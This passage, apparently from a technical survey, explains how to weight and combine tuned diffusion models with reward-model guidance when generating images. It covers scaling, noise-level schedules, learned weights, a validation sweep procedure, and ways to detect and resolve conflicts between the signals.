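
ImageReward runs from about −2 to 2 and the aesthetic scorer VILA from 0 to 1, while PickScore averages about 22 on SDXL images, so a weight of 1 means something different for each. To bring the scales together, *Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2025) replaced VILA's score $r$ with $4r - 2$ and subtracted 19 from PickScore. A reward's influence depends on how much it varies between images for the same prompt, so multiplying by 4 quadruples VILA's influence, but subtracting 19 from PickScore doesn't change the tilted distribution.

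Dividing each reward by its standard deviation removes that difference. During training, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) standardises each reward within a batch before combining them. *Reward Score Matching* (2026), also about training, explains that dividing by a scale term makes gradient estimates more comparable across rewards, so engineers have less to retune when they change the reward.

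The KL coefficient used in tuning, $\beta$, has a similar effect on the implicit signal. For ideal models tuned on the same reward, with $w = 1$ and $\lambda = 5$, the implicit signal supplies 67 per cent of the total strength when $\beta = 0.1$ and 29 per cent when $\beta = 0.5$.

The sampler's code can also hide a conversion. Jeon and Kim write reward guidance for flow models as an addition to the sample itself, with a strength $\lambda_t$ that includes any scaling by noise level. For the mixture $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ and a step of size $\Delta t$, adding $\lambda$ times the gradient to the score is the same as using

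$$\lambda_t = \lambda\, \frac{t}{1-t}\, \Delta t .$$

Keeping $\lambda$ constant therefore requires a $\lambda_t$ that is 81 times as large at $t = 0.9$ as at $t = 0.1$. Holding $\lambda_t$ constant instead makes $\lambda$ 81 times as large at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.9$.

Even in consistent units, the size of the gradient changes during sampling. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports that guidance gradients were often very small and fluctuated with the noise level, so a single multiplier might not suit every step. It therefore rescales each gradient so that its largest entry is 1. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) also normalises the guidance gradient, because the gradient and the score had different orders of magnitude.

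### One step with and without norm matching

For example, a noisy state with two coordinates might have a score difference of $d = (1, 0)$ and a reward gradient of $g = (0, 5)$, which is five times as long. Giving both a weight of 1 produces the guidance $(1, 5)$. This is only 11 degrees from the reward gradient, so the tuned model has little effect on the direction of the step.

Norm matching rescales the reward gradient to the length of the score difference:

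$$s = s_{\mathrm{ref}} + w\, d + \lambda\, \frac{\|d\|}{\|g\|}\, g .$$

The guidance becomes $(1, 1)$, halfway between the two directions. Its length also falls from 5.1 to 1.4, so norm matching changes the total strength as well as each direction's share. To compare the two rules at equal strength, the engineer would have to multiply the matched guidance by 3.6.

Under this rule, the sampler no longer has a known joint target density, because the factor $\|d\|/\|g\|$ varies from one noisy state to another and the rescaled vector is generally not the gradient of any function. For the same reason, $\lambda$ no longer corresponds to a KL-regularised objective. The rule also discards the information in the gradient's length. If a reward peaks at 2, its gradient shrinks to zero there, so the push on the sample fades as it nears the peak. After norm matching, the push stays as long as the score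 difference and reverses direction at the peak.

A compromise is to measure each vector's average length at every noise level beforehand and use the ratio of those averages as the multiplier. The multiplier then depends only on the noise level, so the reward term remains a gradient at each level, and the weight at the last level defines the target for clean images. Another option is to keep full norm matching for the proposals and reweight the particles, since the weights described earlier apply to any proposer with known step probabilities.

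Evidence that normalisation helps comes mainly from training. *Reward-Instruct* (2025) found that a plain weighted sum could fail to raise all the rewards, whereas normalising each gradient before averaging raised them together. Even with several rewards, the generator could still learn an undesirable distribution without a separate penalty on changes to its weights. *MARBLE* finds the shortest weighted average of the normalised gradients. For two gradients of equal length, this is always the plain average, so the solver would add nothing when there is one implicit and one explicit signal.

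### Fixed unit weights

The simplest rule sets every weight to 1. Lu and colleagues did this with five pairs of models at once, without normalising the score differences, so the experiment tested several implicit signals and no explicit one. The directions differed greatly in average length:

| Pair | Average length of score difference |
|---|---|
| Safety | 26.3 |
| Realism | 21.8 |
| Redness | 10.8 |
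| General preference (DPO) | 9.0 |
| ImageReward preference (DPO) | 4.7 |

A direction's length is a poor guide to its effect on the finished image. The safety direction was 5.6 times as long as the ImageReward direction, close to the ratio in the worked step, but the combination still scored above the base model on all five measures. It did so again when Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment on another machine. ImageReward rose from 0.86 to 1.21 even though its own pair had the shortest direction, probably because other pairs raised it too. Redness barely changed, from 5.91 to 5.94.

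The combination's scores on the first 200 of the 500 prompts are hard to reconcile with its scores on all 500. Lu and colleagues list a redness of 6.44 and a realism score of 2.58 for the first 200, compared with 5.94 and 4.12 for all 500. A baseline that merged the five models' parameters scored about the same on both sets, so the prompts alone probably don't explain the difference.

That baseline also shows why the total strength must still be chosen when the weights are equal. Lu and colleagues multiplied all five parameter changes by one shared factor, which kept their shares equal. Raising this factor from 0.3 to 1 increased redness from 5.81 to 6.48, but lowered PickScore from 22.57 to 22.13 and realism from 3.54 to 2.23.

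### A sweep on validation prompts

For single pairs, Lu and colleagues generated images at a series of weights from 0.25 upwards and compared their PickScores on Pick-a-Pic validation prompts. With the DPO-tuned SDXL, PickScore rose and then fell as $w$ increased. They chose their default of 0.75 from this sweep, and images generated at that weight narrowly beat the tuned model's on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts. For the models trained on preferred and rejected images, they extended the sweep to 5.

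The advantage did not carry over to ImageRewardDB, where the same weight scored 1.030 on ImageReward, compared with 1.040 for the tuned checkpoint. The tuned checkpoint is the same rule at $w = 1$, so the sweep brought no improvement on this test. The 0.010 gap has no error bars and may be noise. Both the prompts and the scorer had changed, so it is unclear which change mattered.

The best weight also depends on the pair, as the earlier results for the KTO model and the two art styles showed. Other sampler settings also matter. *Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion's default classifier-free guidance scale of 7.5 can produce oversaturated images after fine-tuning. An engineer who changes the checkpoint should therefore sweep that scale again before attributing poor images to $w$ or $\lambda$.

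### Schedules over noise levels

A schedule lets the weights change during sampling. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced an early version, Annealed Importance Guidance, for models tuned by sending reward gradients back through the sampler. In the notation used here, the implicit weight rises from 0 in pure noise to 1 at the end:

$$s = s_{\mathrm{ref}} + w_t \left( s_{\mathrm{tuned}} - s_{\mathrm{ref}} \right), \qquad w_t = \left( \frac{T-t}{T} \right)^{p} .$$

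With $p = 2$, the tuned model's weight is 0.25 halfway through sampling and 0.56 after three quarters of the steps. The reference model has more influence early on, which preserves variety while the image is still taking shape. Later, the tuned model moves the sample towards the nearest high-reward version of the image that has formed.

The developers asked 36 people to compare sets of nine images from the tuned model with sets of nine from the annealed sampler, which used the implicit signal alone, without a reward model. Across four combinations of generator and reward, 77 to 87 per cent of votes on diversity favoured annealing. Annealing also received more votes than the tuned model on quality in all four, while most votes on prompt match were ties.

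Because $w_t$ ends at 1, the schedule's final target is the tuned model's distribution. A sampler that fully converged at every noise level would therefore lose the extra variety. Annealing works because ordinary sampling rarely undoes what was set in the early steps. This is also a weakness when the reward concerns the number or position of objects, since the reference model may have fixed the wrong layout before the tuned model has much influence. The developers acknowledge that their method did little to improve how well images match their prompts.

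The damped reward schedule for the explicit weight also starts low and rises, but it does so to correct a bias in the gradient. The crystal-generation method allows rising, falling and constant strengths, and can save time by applying guidance only at every $M$th step. Skipping steps also reduces the total guidance, so changing $M$ means choosing the strength again.

### Weights set by the user

Cheng and colleagues let the user control each reward's share and the strength of the tuning separately. They tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward and another on VILA, both with a KL coefficient of 0.1, and averaged the two models' predictions with a share chosen for each request. A second control mixes a tuned model with the reference model. Giving the tuned model a weight of $w$ changes the effective KL coefficient from $\beta$ to $\beta/w$.

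They compared the first control with a model retrained for each share and with a sampler that used the gradients of both explicit rewards. Each table cell lists the ImageReward score, then the rescaled VILA score. The untuned model scored 0.22 on ImageReward and −0.15 on rescaled VILA.

| ImageReward's share | Averaged predictions | Retrained model | Reward gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43, 0.54 | 0.61, 0.48 | 0.21, 0.42 |
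| 0.5 | 0.70, 0.32 | 0.75, 0.34 | 0.23, 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.83, 0.03 | 0.90, −0.14 | 0.27, 0.00 |

Averaging came close to retraining and took 11 seconds per image, compared with 122 for the reward gradients. Raising the share from 0.2 to 0.5 added 0.27 to ImageReward, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 added 0.13, so a user would have to learn from examples what the control does.

The test used 25 prompts about coloured objects and scored the images with the same rewards used to train the models, so it shows that the method can control those scores but not that it produces better images. Cheng and colleagues also derive a bound on the error of their approximation. The bound grows as the KL coefficient shrinks, and they warn that the method may fail if a user lowers the coefficient too far.

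### Weights learned per prompt or per step

A small network can choose the weight instead. In *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model*, Galashov, Pokle and colleagues (2025) trained one to set the classifier-free guidance weight from the prompt and the noise levels at the start and end of a step. They added noise to a real image, removed some of it with guidance, and compared the result with the same image noised directly to the lower level. The network was trained to choose weights that would make the distributions of these two kinds of noisy image match, while the generator stayed frozen.

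The ImageNet results are reported as FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. A constant weight scored 2.40, a constant weight restricted to the middle noise levels scored 2.11, and the learned weights scored 1.99. Without information about the image's class, the learned weights scored 2.07, so most of the gain over a constant came from varying the weight with noise level. The network still varied guidance strength by class, giving prairie chickens no guidance and paintbrushes the most.

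For text prompts, Galashov and colleagues also added an explicit reward, the CLIP score, to the network's training objective:

| Guidance weight | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| No extra guidance | 24.74 | 0.278 |
| Hand-picked constant | 31.2 | 0.306 |
| Learned | 18.01 | 0.295 |
| Learned with CLIP reward | 28.37 | 0.306 |

The reward raised the CLIP score only to the level of the hand-picked constant and erased most of the improvement in FID. It also needed its own multiplier, which they set to 100,000, so learning the guidance weight still left another weight to choose. They kept the distribution-matching term in the objective because maximising the reward alone could lead the network to exploit it.

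*UniGuide* (Hegazy, Bagheri Shouraki and colleagues, 2026) also adapts the weights to the sample. At each step, a network sets two guidance weights using eight measurements, including the noise level, the size of the guidance difference and the agreement between the prompted and unprompted predictions. The user also specifies how much to favour matching the requested class over diversity. *UniGuide* trains the network with reinforcement learning, after standardising the learning signal from each objective.

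When both objectives counted equally, the smaller of two ImageNet generators reached an HPSv2 score of 0.243, compared with 0.227 for the best hand-set method. Precision, the share of samples that look like real images, rose from 0.64 to 0.69. But recall, the share of the real images' variety that the samples cover, was 0.36, compared with 0.54 to 0.60 for the hand-set methods. The diversity reward measured distances between images in a group, and a network can increase those distances without covering the missing kinds of image. Hegazy and colleagues call the results preliminary. The learned schedules also differed between the two generators, so a schedule learned for one may not suit the other.

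Both networks control classifier-free guidance. A similar network for the joint rule could take the lengths of $d$ and $g$ and the angle between them and return $w$ and $\lambda$, but neither team tested this. For a first system, a sweep over constant weights is easier to check.

### A selection procedure

It is better to sweep $w$ and $\lambda$ together, because two related rewards can count the same preference twice, and the best $\lambda$ may then fall as $w$ rises.

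1. Fix the two generators, the reward model, the number of steps and the classifier-free guidance scale. Choose validation prompts that resemble the intended use and did not appear in training.
2. Generate several reference images per prompt and measure the standard deviation of the explicit reward within each prompt. Setting $\lambda$ to one divided by the average makes an image that is one standard deviation better about 2.7 times as likely, relative to an average one.
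3. Try $w$ at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Combine each value with $\lambda = 0$ and four positive values, each three times the last, around the value from step 2. This grid includes the reference, the tuned model and each signal alone.
4. Make at least four images per prompt at every setting, using the same starting noise across settings. At 70 seconds per image, the earlier estimate for particle steering with a pair of models, 25 settings on 50 prompts would take about 97 hours on one GPU. A coarse grid on few prompts should therefore come before a finer one.
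5. Judge quality with a reward model that neither guided the sampler nor learned from the same data as the guiding signals. Use a human panel for the few best settings.
6. Measure diversity within each prompt, and also check recall against a varied set of real images where one is available.
7. Estimate the distance from the reference. For a sampler that adds fresh noise, the KL divergence of the finished images is at most

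$$\mathbb{E} \sum_t \frac{\left\| \mu_{\mathrm{guided}} - \mu_{\mathrm{ref}} \right\|^2}{2\eta_t^2},$$

where the average runs over guided sampling paths, $\mu_{\mathrm{guided}}$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the means of the guided and reference steps, and $\eta_t^2$ is their shared variance. Cheng and colleagues use the same kind of step-by-step bound in tuning. For best-of-N, the engineer can instead average the summed log-ratio of guided to reference step probabilities over the selected images' paths, and add $\log N$.

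8. Plot held-out quality against diversity, and again against distance from the reference, with one point per setting. Discard any setting that another beats on all three measures. If the guiding reward keeps rising while held-out quality falls, the weights are too high. Among settings whose quality is too close to separate, prefer the one nearest the reference.
9. Test the chosen setting once on new prompts, against the tuned model at $w = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$. Picking the best of 25 settings inflates its validation score, just as selecting images by a reward inflates that reward, so the validation score can't serve as the final result.

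## What happens when the two signals disagree

Suppose tuning has made soft, painterly portraits more common, while the reward model gives higher scores to sharp photographs. A sampler that uses both can go wrong in several ways. The two guidance directions may cancel, leaving only the reference model to guide sampling, or one may overpower the other. Their sum may push the sample off-manifold, into a region that contains no realistic images and where the networks predict badly. The two signals may also favour different modes, so that no single image satisfies both.

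### Cancellation and dominance

Let the score difference be $d = (1, 0)$ and the reward gradient be $g = (-0.8, 0.6)$. Both have length 1, and the angle between them is 143 degrees. Their sum, $(0.2, 0.6)$, has length 0.63, compared with 2 if they pointed in the same direction. A small step along the sum still raises both rewards, but at a rate of only 0.2 each, whereas following $d$ alone would raise the implicit reward at a rate of 1.

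When the two vectors are equally long, moving along their sum never lowers either reward. Each reward changes at a rate of $1 + \cos\phi$, which can't be negative, where $\phi$ is the angle between the vectors. When the lengths differ, the sum can lower the reward that corresponds to the shorter vector. For example, doubling $g$ gives the sum $(-0.6, 1.2)$, which lowers the implicit reward. In this example, the reversal begins once $g$ is more than 1.25 times as long as $d$. Norm matching prevents this reversal when the two weights are equal, but the vectors can still cancel.

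Cancellation can also be the right result. If one signal pushes toward more saturated colours and the other toward less, the sampler should leave saturation unchanged. However, the sum of the two vectors is short both when the signals are weak and when they are strong but opposed, so an engineer should record each vector's length and the angle between them before adding them.

*When Safety Collides* (2026) studies safety methods that steer a single image generator away from harmful content. These methods compute a steering direction from the difference between the generator's noise predictions for the user's prompt and for a harmful reference prompt. The paper reports that directions for different categories of harm interfered with one another and made the output less safe. Directions computed this way can therefore conflict even without a reward model.

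*From Competition to Synergy* (2025) examined conflicts between explicit rewards in 300 groups of 12 images, made while training a generator to place a given subject in new scenes. In a typical group, about 50.2 per cent of the images had conflicting reward signals. If a conflict means that one reward is above the group's average and the other is below it, two unrelated rewards would conflict about half the time, so the figure is evidence that the rewards were largely independent rather than opposed.

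### Drift and separate modes

Conflict between the signals causes drift by holding a sample between two modes. For example, if a robot arm could pass an obstacle on either side, one signal may push it left and the other right, and the average of the two paths goes through the obstacle. Strong guidance can also cause drift when the signals agree, because their vectors add up to the largest step when they point the same way.

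Sampling from the joint target doesn't require such an average. In the earlier two-image example, the samples were divided between A and B without blending them. But early in sampling, the clean estimate is itself a blend, so the reward gradient at that stage may give little information about either mode.

Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* with two rewards that each have two peaks, one of which they share. The shared peak is the best place for a sample to end up, but between the other two peaks, the gradients cancel at a point where neither reward nor their sum is at its highest. Nearby samples settle there because every small move away lowers the total reward.

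Du and Song note that earlier researchers in robot control found stronger guidance could make a diffusion policy's movements jerky or incoherent. To address this, they adopt a method that repeats each denoising step several times with fresh noise. This allows stronger guidance without spoiling the trajectory, but requires more computation.

### Conflict at different noise levels

The angle between two signals can change a great deal during sampling. In *Triadic Dynamics Aware Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems*, Bang, Mun and colleagues (2026) measured this angle in image restoration, where a generator reconstructs a sharp image from a degraded one. Their sampler combined classifier-free guidance with data-consistency guidance, which pushes the clean estimate toward one that would match the degraded image if it were degraded in the same way.

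In a test on 100 images enlarged eightfold, the cosine of the angle between the two directions was mostly negative at high noise and approached zero as the noise fell. A larger classifier-free guidance scale worsened the conflict at high noise. The error against the degraded image then fell more slowly, and at high guidance scales a tiger gained stripes that weren't in the original.

They also derive the effect of the guidance scale $\gamma$ on that error. Let $y$ be the degraded image, $A$ the operation that degrades a clean one, and $b_{\mathrm{dc}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{cfg}}$ the two directions before scaling. For a small step of size $\Delta t$, the expected error of the next clean estimate changes with $\gamma$ at the rate

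$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\, \| y - A\hat{x}_0 \|^2 \approx -\Delta t\, \langle b_{\mathrm{dc}}, b_{\mathrm{cfg}} \rangle .$$

When the directions oppose each other the inner product is negative, so a higher scale raises the error.

This experiment has a similar structure to the joint rule. Classifier-free guidance is a difference between two scores, like the implicit signal, and data-consistency guidance is the gradient of an explicit function at the clean estimate, like a reward gradient. The experiment supports the view that disagreement depends on noise level, although a tuned model and a reward model might show a different pattern. Bang and colleagues could also tell that the prompt guidance was at fault because the degraded image was known, but there is no equivalent reference for checking two preference signals.

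A cosine near zero late in sampling means that following one direction has little immediate effect on the other's objective, not that the signals have come to agree. Unrelated directions in a space with many coordinates normally have a cosine near zero. SDXL's latent space has 65,536 coordinates for a 1,024-pixel square image, and two random directions there typically have a cosine within 0.004 of zero.

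Bang and colleagues responded with a schedule that starts with strong data-consistency guidance and plenty of fresh noise, and reduces both over time while increasing classifier-free guidance. They add the noise because raising either guidance scale turned the sampler's movement away from the unprompted model's score, which points towards more probable images, and adding noise turned it back. Their full method beat earlier restoration methods on fidelity and realism, but it changed three schedules at once, so the improvement can't be credited to less conflict alone.

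### The error bound in Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance

Yu and colleagues studied several explicit rewards guiding one flow model. They bound the squared Wasserstein distance between the sampler's output and its target, a measure of how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For $G$ rewards whose guidance vectors all have length $\mu$, the bound has the form

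$$\mathcal{E} \;\lesssim\; \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{coupling}} + G(G-1)\,\mu^2 \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\left[ 1 - \cos\phi_t \right] dt + \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{local}} ,$$

where $\cos\phi_t$ is the average cosine over all pairs of rewards. The coupling error arises because the sampler keeps the original pairing between starting noise and finished samples, although the new target may need a different one. The local error is the familiar one from taking the reward gradient at a single clean estimate.

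The middle term grows with misalignment. For two unit vectors, the integrand, including the factor in front, is 0 when they point in the same direction, 2 when they are perpendicular, and 3.6 for the vectors $d$ and $g$ above. It equals the squared length lost in the addition. The sum of $d$ and $g$ has squared length 0.4, instead of the 4 it would have if they pointed in the same direction.

The proof behind the misalignment term makes strong assumptions. Besides equal lengths, it assumes that the length of the exact guidance equals the sum of the lengths of the separate vectors, which fails in simple cases. For example, suppose the rewards are $-(x-1)^2/2$ and $-(x+1)^2/2$ and the reference distribution is symmetric about 0. When the clean estimate is 0, the gradients correctly cancel because the total reward peaks there, yet the misalignment term is at its maximum. Two copies of the reward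 $-x^2/2$ have parallel gradients, so the term is zero. But if the possible endings have a variance of 0.5, adding the two exact guidance vectors gives guidance that is a third too strong. This is the composition error that occurs even without conflict. The angle is therefore better used as a warning sign than as a measure of error.

### The gate and the learned correction

The method keeps the cheap sum of gradients where the rewards agree and replaces it with a learned direction where they don't:

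$$g_{\mathrm{car}} = (1-q)\, g_{\mathrm{sum}} + q\, \nabla V(x_t) .$$

The gate $q$ lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the conflict score, $1 - \cos\phi$. The small network $V$ predicts the final reward from a noisy state. Yu and colleagues train it by running the guided sampler to the end, scoring the results, and fitting $V$ to those scores. They use only states where $q$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Because the sampler adds no fresh noise, each noisy state leads to one finished sample, so $V$ has a single final reward to predict for each state.

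The first test used three clusters of points in two dimensions and two classifiers as rewards. The other tests had a simulated robot cross a maze or stack one cube on another while avoiding obstacles that weren't in its training data. The first row of the table gives coverage, the percentage of samples within two standard deviations of a correct cluster's centre. The other rows give task success, also in per cent. Projection removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. Particle steering is a version designed for flow models.

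| Test | Plain sum | Projection | Particle steering | Conflict-aware guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, conflicting classifiers | 71.7 | 75.2 | 90.8 | 93.8 |
| Maze, two fixed obstacles | 16 | 27 | 100 | 79 |
| Maze, one fixed and one moving obstacle | 12 | 18 | 100 | 36 |
| Cube stacking, two obstacles | 12 | 0 | 32 | 72 |
| Cube stacking, two obstacles and smooth movement | 9 | 0 | 24 | 61 |

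The rise from 9 to 61 per cent is impressive, and sampling took only about 10 per cent longer. Constraint violations fell from 1.8 to 0.4 per run. However, the unguided policy succeeded every time when there were no extra constraints, which means that much of the gain came from reversing damage done by the plain sum. In the mazes, particle steering reached the goal more often, but it took about three times as long and collided with obstacles more often.

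In the cluster results, coverage hardly changed when the two classifiers agreed, which supports the link with conflict. Coverage is less convincing as a sign of accuracy, because a perfect sampler of a two-dimensional normal cluster would put only 86.5 per cent of its samples within two standard deviations of the centre. Scores above 90 may mean the samples are bunched too tightly.

### Applying the method to an implicit and an explicit signal

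All the rewards in these experiments are explicit, so extending the method to a tuned model combined with a reward model is an inference. The angle between $d$ and $g$ is easy to compute, since the sampler already has both vectors. Training the correction network $V$ is harder because it requires the total reward of each finished image, including the implicit reward, which takes a lot of compute to evaluate. The earlier shortcut of adding up step log-ratios along the path can't be used here, because it requires fresh noise and this method relies on a sampler that adds none.

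If an engineer instead treats the tuned model as the base and adds one explicit reward, the gate can't detect a conflict between the tuned model and the reward model. It compares rewards only with one another, not with the base model, and this setup has only one reward.

The threshold would also need recalibrating. If the gate value is half the conflict score, perpendicular vectors get 0.5, well above the 0.2 threshold that Yu and colleagues used for images and robots. Since unrelated directions in image space are nearly perpendicular, the correction would almost always be active. That matters because a threshold of 0 lowered the average probability that the classifiers gave the requested labels from about 94 to 68.4 per cent in the cluster test.

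Yu and colleagues say that CLIP's image reward also makes the correction hard to train stably, because the reward is not smooth and can produce artefacts that raise the score without improving the image. On face editing with prompts such as "sad" and "angry" together, the method raised a measure of preserved identity from 0.543 to 0.681, but the CLIP score rose only from 0.290 to 0.291. Other neural reward models may cause the same problem.

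### Missing candidates

When the tuned model proposes images and the reward model selects among them, no vectors need cancel. Disagreement causes a failure of supply instead. Suppose the reward model favours a mode that contains 5 per cent of the tuned model's samples. The probability that eight independent candidates all miss it is

$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66 .$$

It takes 59 candidates to bring this below 5 per cent. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, because it changes only the weights of existing candidates.

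Extrapolating the tuned model makes the shortage worse. If the reference model puts 30 per cent of its samples in that mode, tuning has cut the odds of a sample landing there from 0.43 to 0.053. Setting $w = 2$ cuts them by the same factor again, to about 0.0065, and eight candidates then all miss the mode 95 per cent of the time. Eight candidates from the reference model would all miss it only 6 per cent of the time, and four from the reference plus four from the tuned model without extrapolation would all miss it 20 per cent of the time. Mixing candidates from both models in best-of-N takes little extra compute and helps guard against missing the mode, although the reference model's candidates may be worse in other respects.

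Particle steering can lose a mode even when one particle is moving toward it. If an early check happens while that particle's clean estimate is still too blurry to score well, resampling may remove it. The usual diagnostic, the effective share of particles, doesn't reveal this loss, because particles in the same mode have similar rewards and therefore similar weights, which keeps the share high. Scoring a few reference images for each prompt is a better test. If they regularly score higher than the tuned model's best candidate, selection is probably missing a mode.

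A shortage of images that the reward model scores highly does no harm if those scores are wrong. For example, if the reward model overrates images with garish colours, a tuned model that rarely produces them protects the user from the error.

### Five preferences at once

Lu and colleagues' comparison of five preferences shows that improving one quality can damage another. They scored SDXL, five models tuned from it for different purposes, and two combined samplers on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts. They measured safety as the share of images that a detector does not flag as sexual or otherwise unsafe, and realness with a CLIP score that is higher for images resembling photographs than for those resembling anime.

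| Model or sampler | PickScore | Safety | ImageReward | RedScore | Realness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 22.114 | 0.958 | 0.857 | 5.912 | 3.504 |
| DPO on Pick-a-Pic | 22.405 | 0.932 | 0.871 | 5.581 | 3.063 |
| MaPO on safety data | 22.017 | 0.990 | 0.975 | 5.901 | 0.232 |
| DPO on ImageReward data | 22.079 | 0.956 | 0.834 | 5.737 | 3.065 |
| Fine-tuning for redness | 21.954 | 0.968 | 0.778 | 7.321 | 2.789 |
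| RealVisXL, tuned for realism | 22.681 | 0.930 | 1.140 | 5.588 | 5.725 |
| Particle steering, five explicit rewards | 22.258 | 0.958 | 1.056 | 5.875 | 3.764 |
| Guidance from five pairs of models | 22.475 | 0.974 | 1.210 | 5.938 | 4.117 |

DPO raised PickScore from 22.114 to 22.405 but lowered safety from 0.958 to 0.932. If a sampler combined the tuned model with a safety detector, the two would probably disagree on some prompts. The safety figures correspond to 21 failed images out of 500 before tuning and 34 after it. If the images were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so the drop is plausible but not firmly established.

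The trade-off is clearer with MaPO, where tuning on safety data reduced the failures to five but shifted the images towards anime, so Realness fell almost to zero. A preference signal can therefore conflict with another because of a side effect unrelated to its purpose. The DPO model trained on ImageReward data even lowered ImageReward, so a model's training data does not guarantee the effect of its score difference.

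Guidance from five pairs was the only method in the table to beat SDXL on every measure. The realism pair pushes images away from anime while the safety pair pushes them towards it, and this cancellation may partly explain the result. The improvements were uneven. In the repeat run on another machine, the guided image beat SDXL's on ImageReward for 79 per cent of prompts but on Realness for only 53 per cent, and the gain in safety was three images out of 500.

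Each of these two samplers combines several signals of the same kind, either implicit or explicit. The earlier colour experiment combined both kinds. Each signal alone lowered the other's score, but using them together raised both scores. Signals with opposite effects on average scores therefore don't necessarily cancel when a sampler combines them.

### Choosing a response

The next table shows the results of applying several responses to the vectors introduced at the start, first with equal lengths and then with $g$ five times as long. The rates are how fast each reward changes for a small step along the resulting guidance, with both rewards scaled so that their gradients have length 1.

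| Response | Guidance, equal lengths | Implicit, explicit rate | Guidance, $g$ five times longer | Implicit, explicit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | $(0.2, 0.6)$ | 0.20, 0.20 | $(-3, 3)$ | −3.00, 4.20 |
| Projection of both vectors | $(0.36, 1.08)$ | 0.36, 0.36 | $(0.36, 3.48)$ | 0.36, 1.80 |
| Projection of $g$ only | $(1, 0.6)$ | 1.00, −0.44 | $(1, 3)$ | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Fall back to the reference | $(0, 0)$ | 0, 0 | $(0, 0)$ | 0, 0 |

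When two opposed vectors have equal length, projecting both leaves the direction of their sum unchanged and multiplies its length by $1 - \cos\phi$, or 1.8 here. An engineer who has already matched the norms therefore gets only a longer step from projection. When the lengths differ, projection protects the weaker signal by removing the part of the stronger one that would have outweighed it. This is a mistake if the weaker signal is wrong and the stronger one is correct.

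Projection has performed poorly in experiments. It helped slightly on the clusters and in the mazes, but caused cube stacking to fail completely. Yu and colleagues explain that projection was designed for training, where thousands of later updates can make up for a weakened update, whereas a sampler passes through each noisy state only once.

Gating with a learned correction has the best results, all obtained with explicit rewards. But the correction follows the total reward, so if the reward model overrates a flaw, or its scores have a much larger scale than the implicit reward's, the network learns to resolve conflicts in the reward model's favour. Gating can then optimise the wrong signal more effectively than the plain sum would.

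A hard constraint suits requirements that other qualities can't compensate for. In *From Competition to Synergy*, when the rewards were added together, an image that ignored the prompt received an overall training signal of 0.10, and an image of the wrong subject received 0.08. Because both signals were positive, training encouraged images with a disqualifying flaw. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), which trains a language model, avoids this by suppressing the total reward whenever a basic requirement, such as factual consistency, scores near zero.

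A sampler can enforce a constraint by discarding any candidate that fails a safety check, whatever its PickScore. The constraint depends on the detector's accuracy, and neither preference signal can restore a good image discarded by mistake. The check also has to be explicit, because the implicit reward takes a lot of compute to evaluate. If the tuned model produces no acceptable candidates for a prompt, the system needs a fallback, such as sampling from the reference model or returning nothing.

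Falling back to the reference model means setting both weights to zero at steps where the conflict is severe. The nearest evidence comes from *Lantern* (2026), which trains a generator of particle-detector data by combining the ordinary denoising gradient with an auxiliary one based on physics. It uses the auxiliary gradient only when the conflict is moderate. When the conflict is strong, it drops that gradient and takes a smaller step along the denoising gradient. This method adjusts network parameters rather than samples, and it requires deciding beforehand which gradient to trust.

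The reference model is a weaker choice of signal to trust, because developers tuned it to correct its faults. If one of the two signals is right, falling back on the reference discards it along with the wrong one. This is worse if preference signals conflict mainly at high noise, as Bang and colleagues found for restoration, because the reference would then determine the layout. The annealed schedule has the same weakness.

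When the two signals disagree, the system can flag the case for a person to decide. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) does this while learning a reward for robot behaviour. It uses an ensemble of reward models to compare pairs of movements. The disagreement score is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when they split evenly, and only pairs that score above a threshold go to a person. With just one implicit and one explicit reward, the score could only be 0 or 1, so an engineer would have to set the threshold on the size of the disagreement instead.

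Given the accuracies reported earlier for the best explicit and implicit rewards on Pick-a-Pic, and assuming independent errors, the two would disagree on 45 per cent of pairs, so review could be expensive. The explicit reward would be right in 65 per cent of those disagreements, which makes it the better default for ordinary images when nobody is available to check. Both would be wrong on about 11 per cent of all pairs, or more if they tend to make the same errors. The system would never send those pairs for review, because the signals agree on them.
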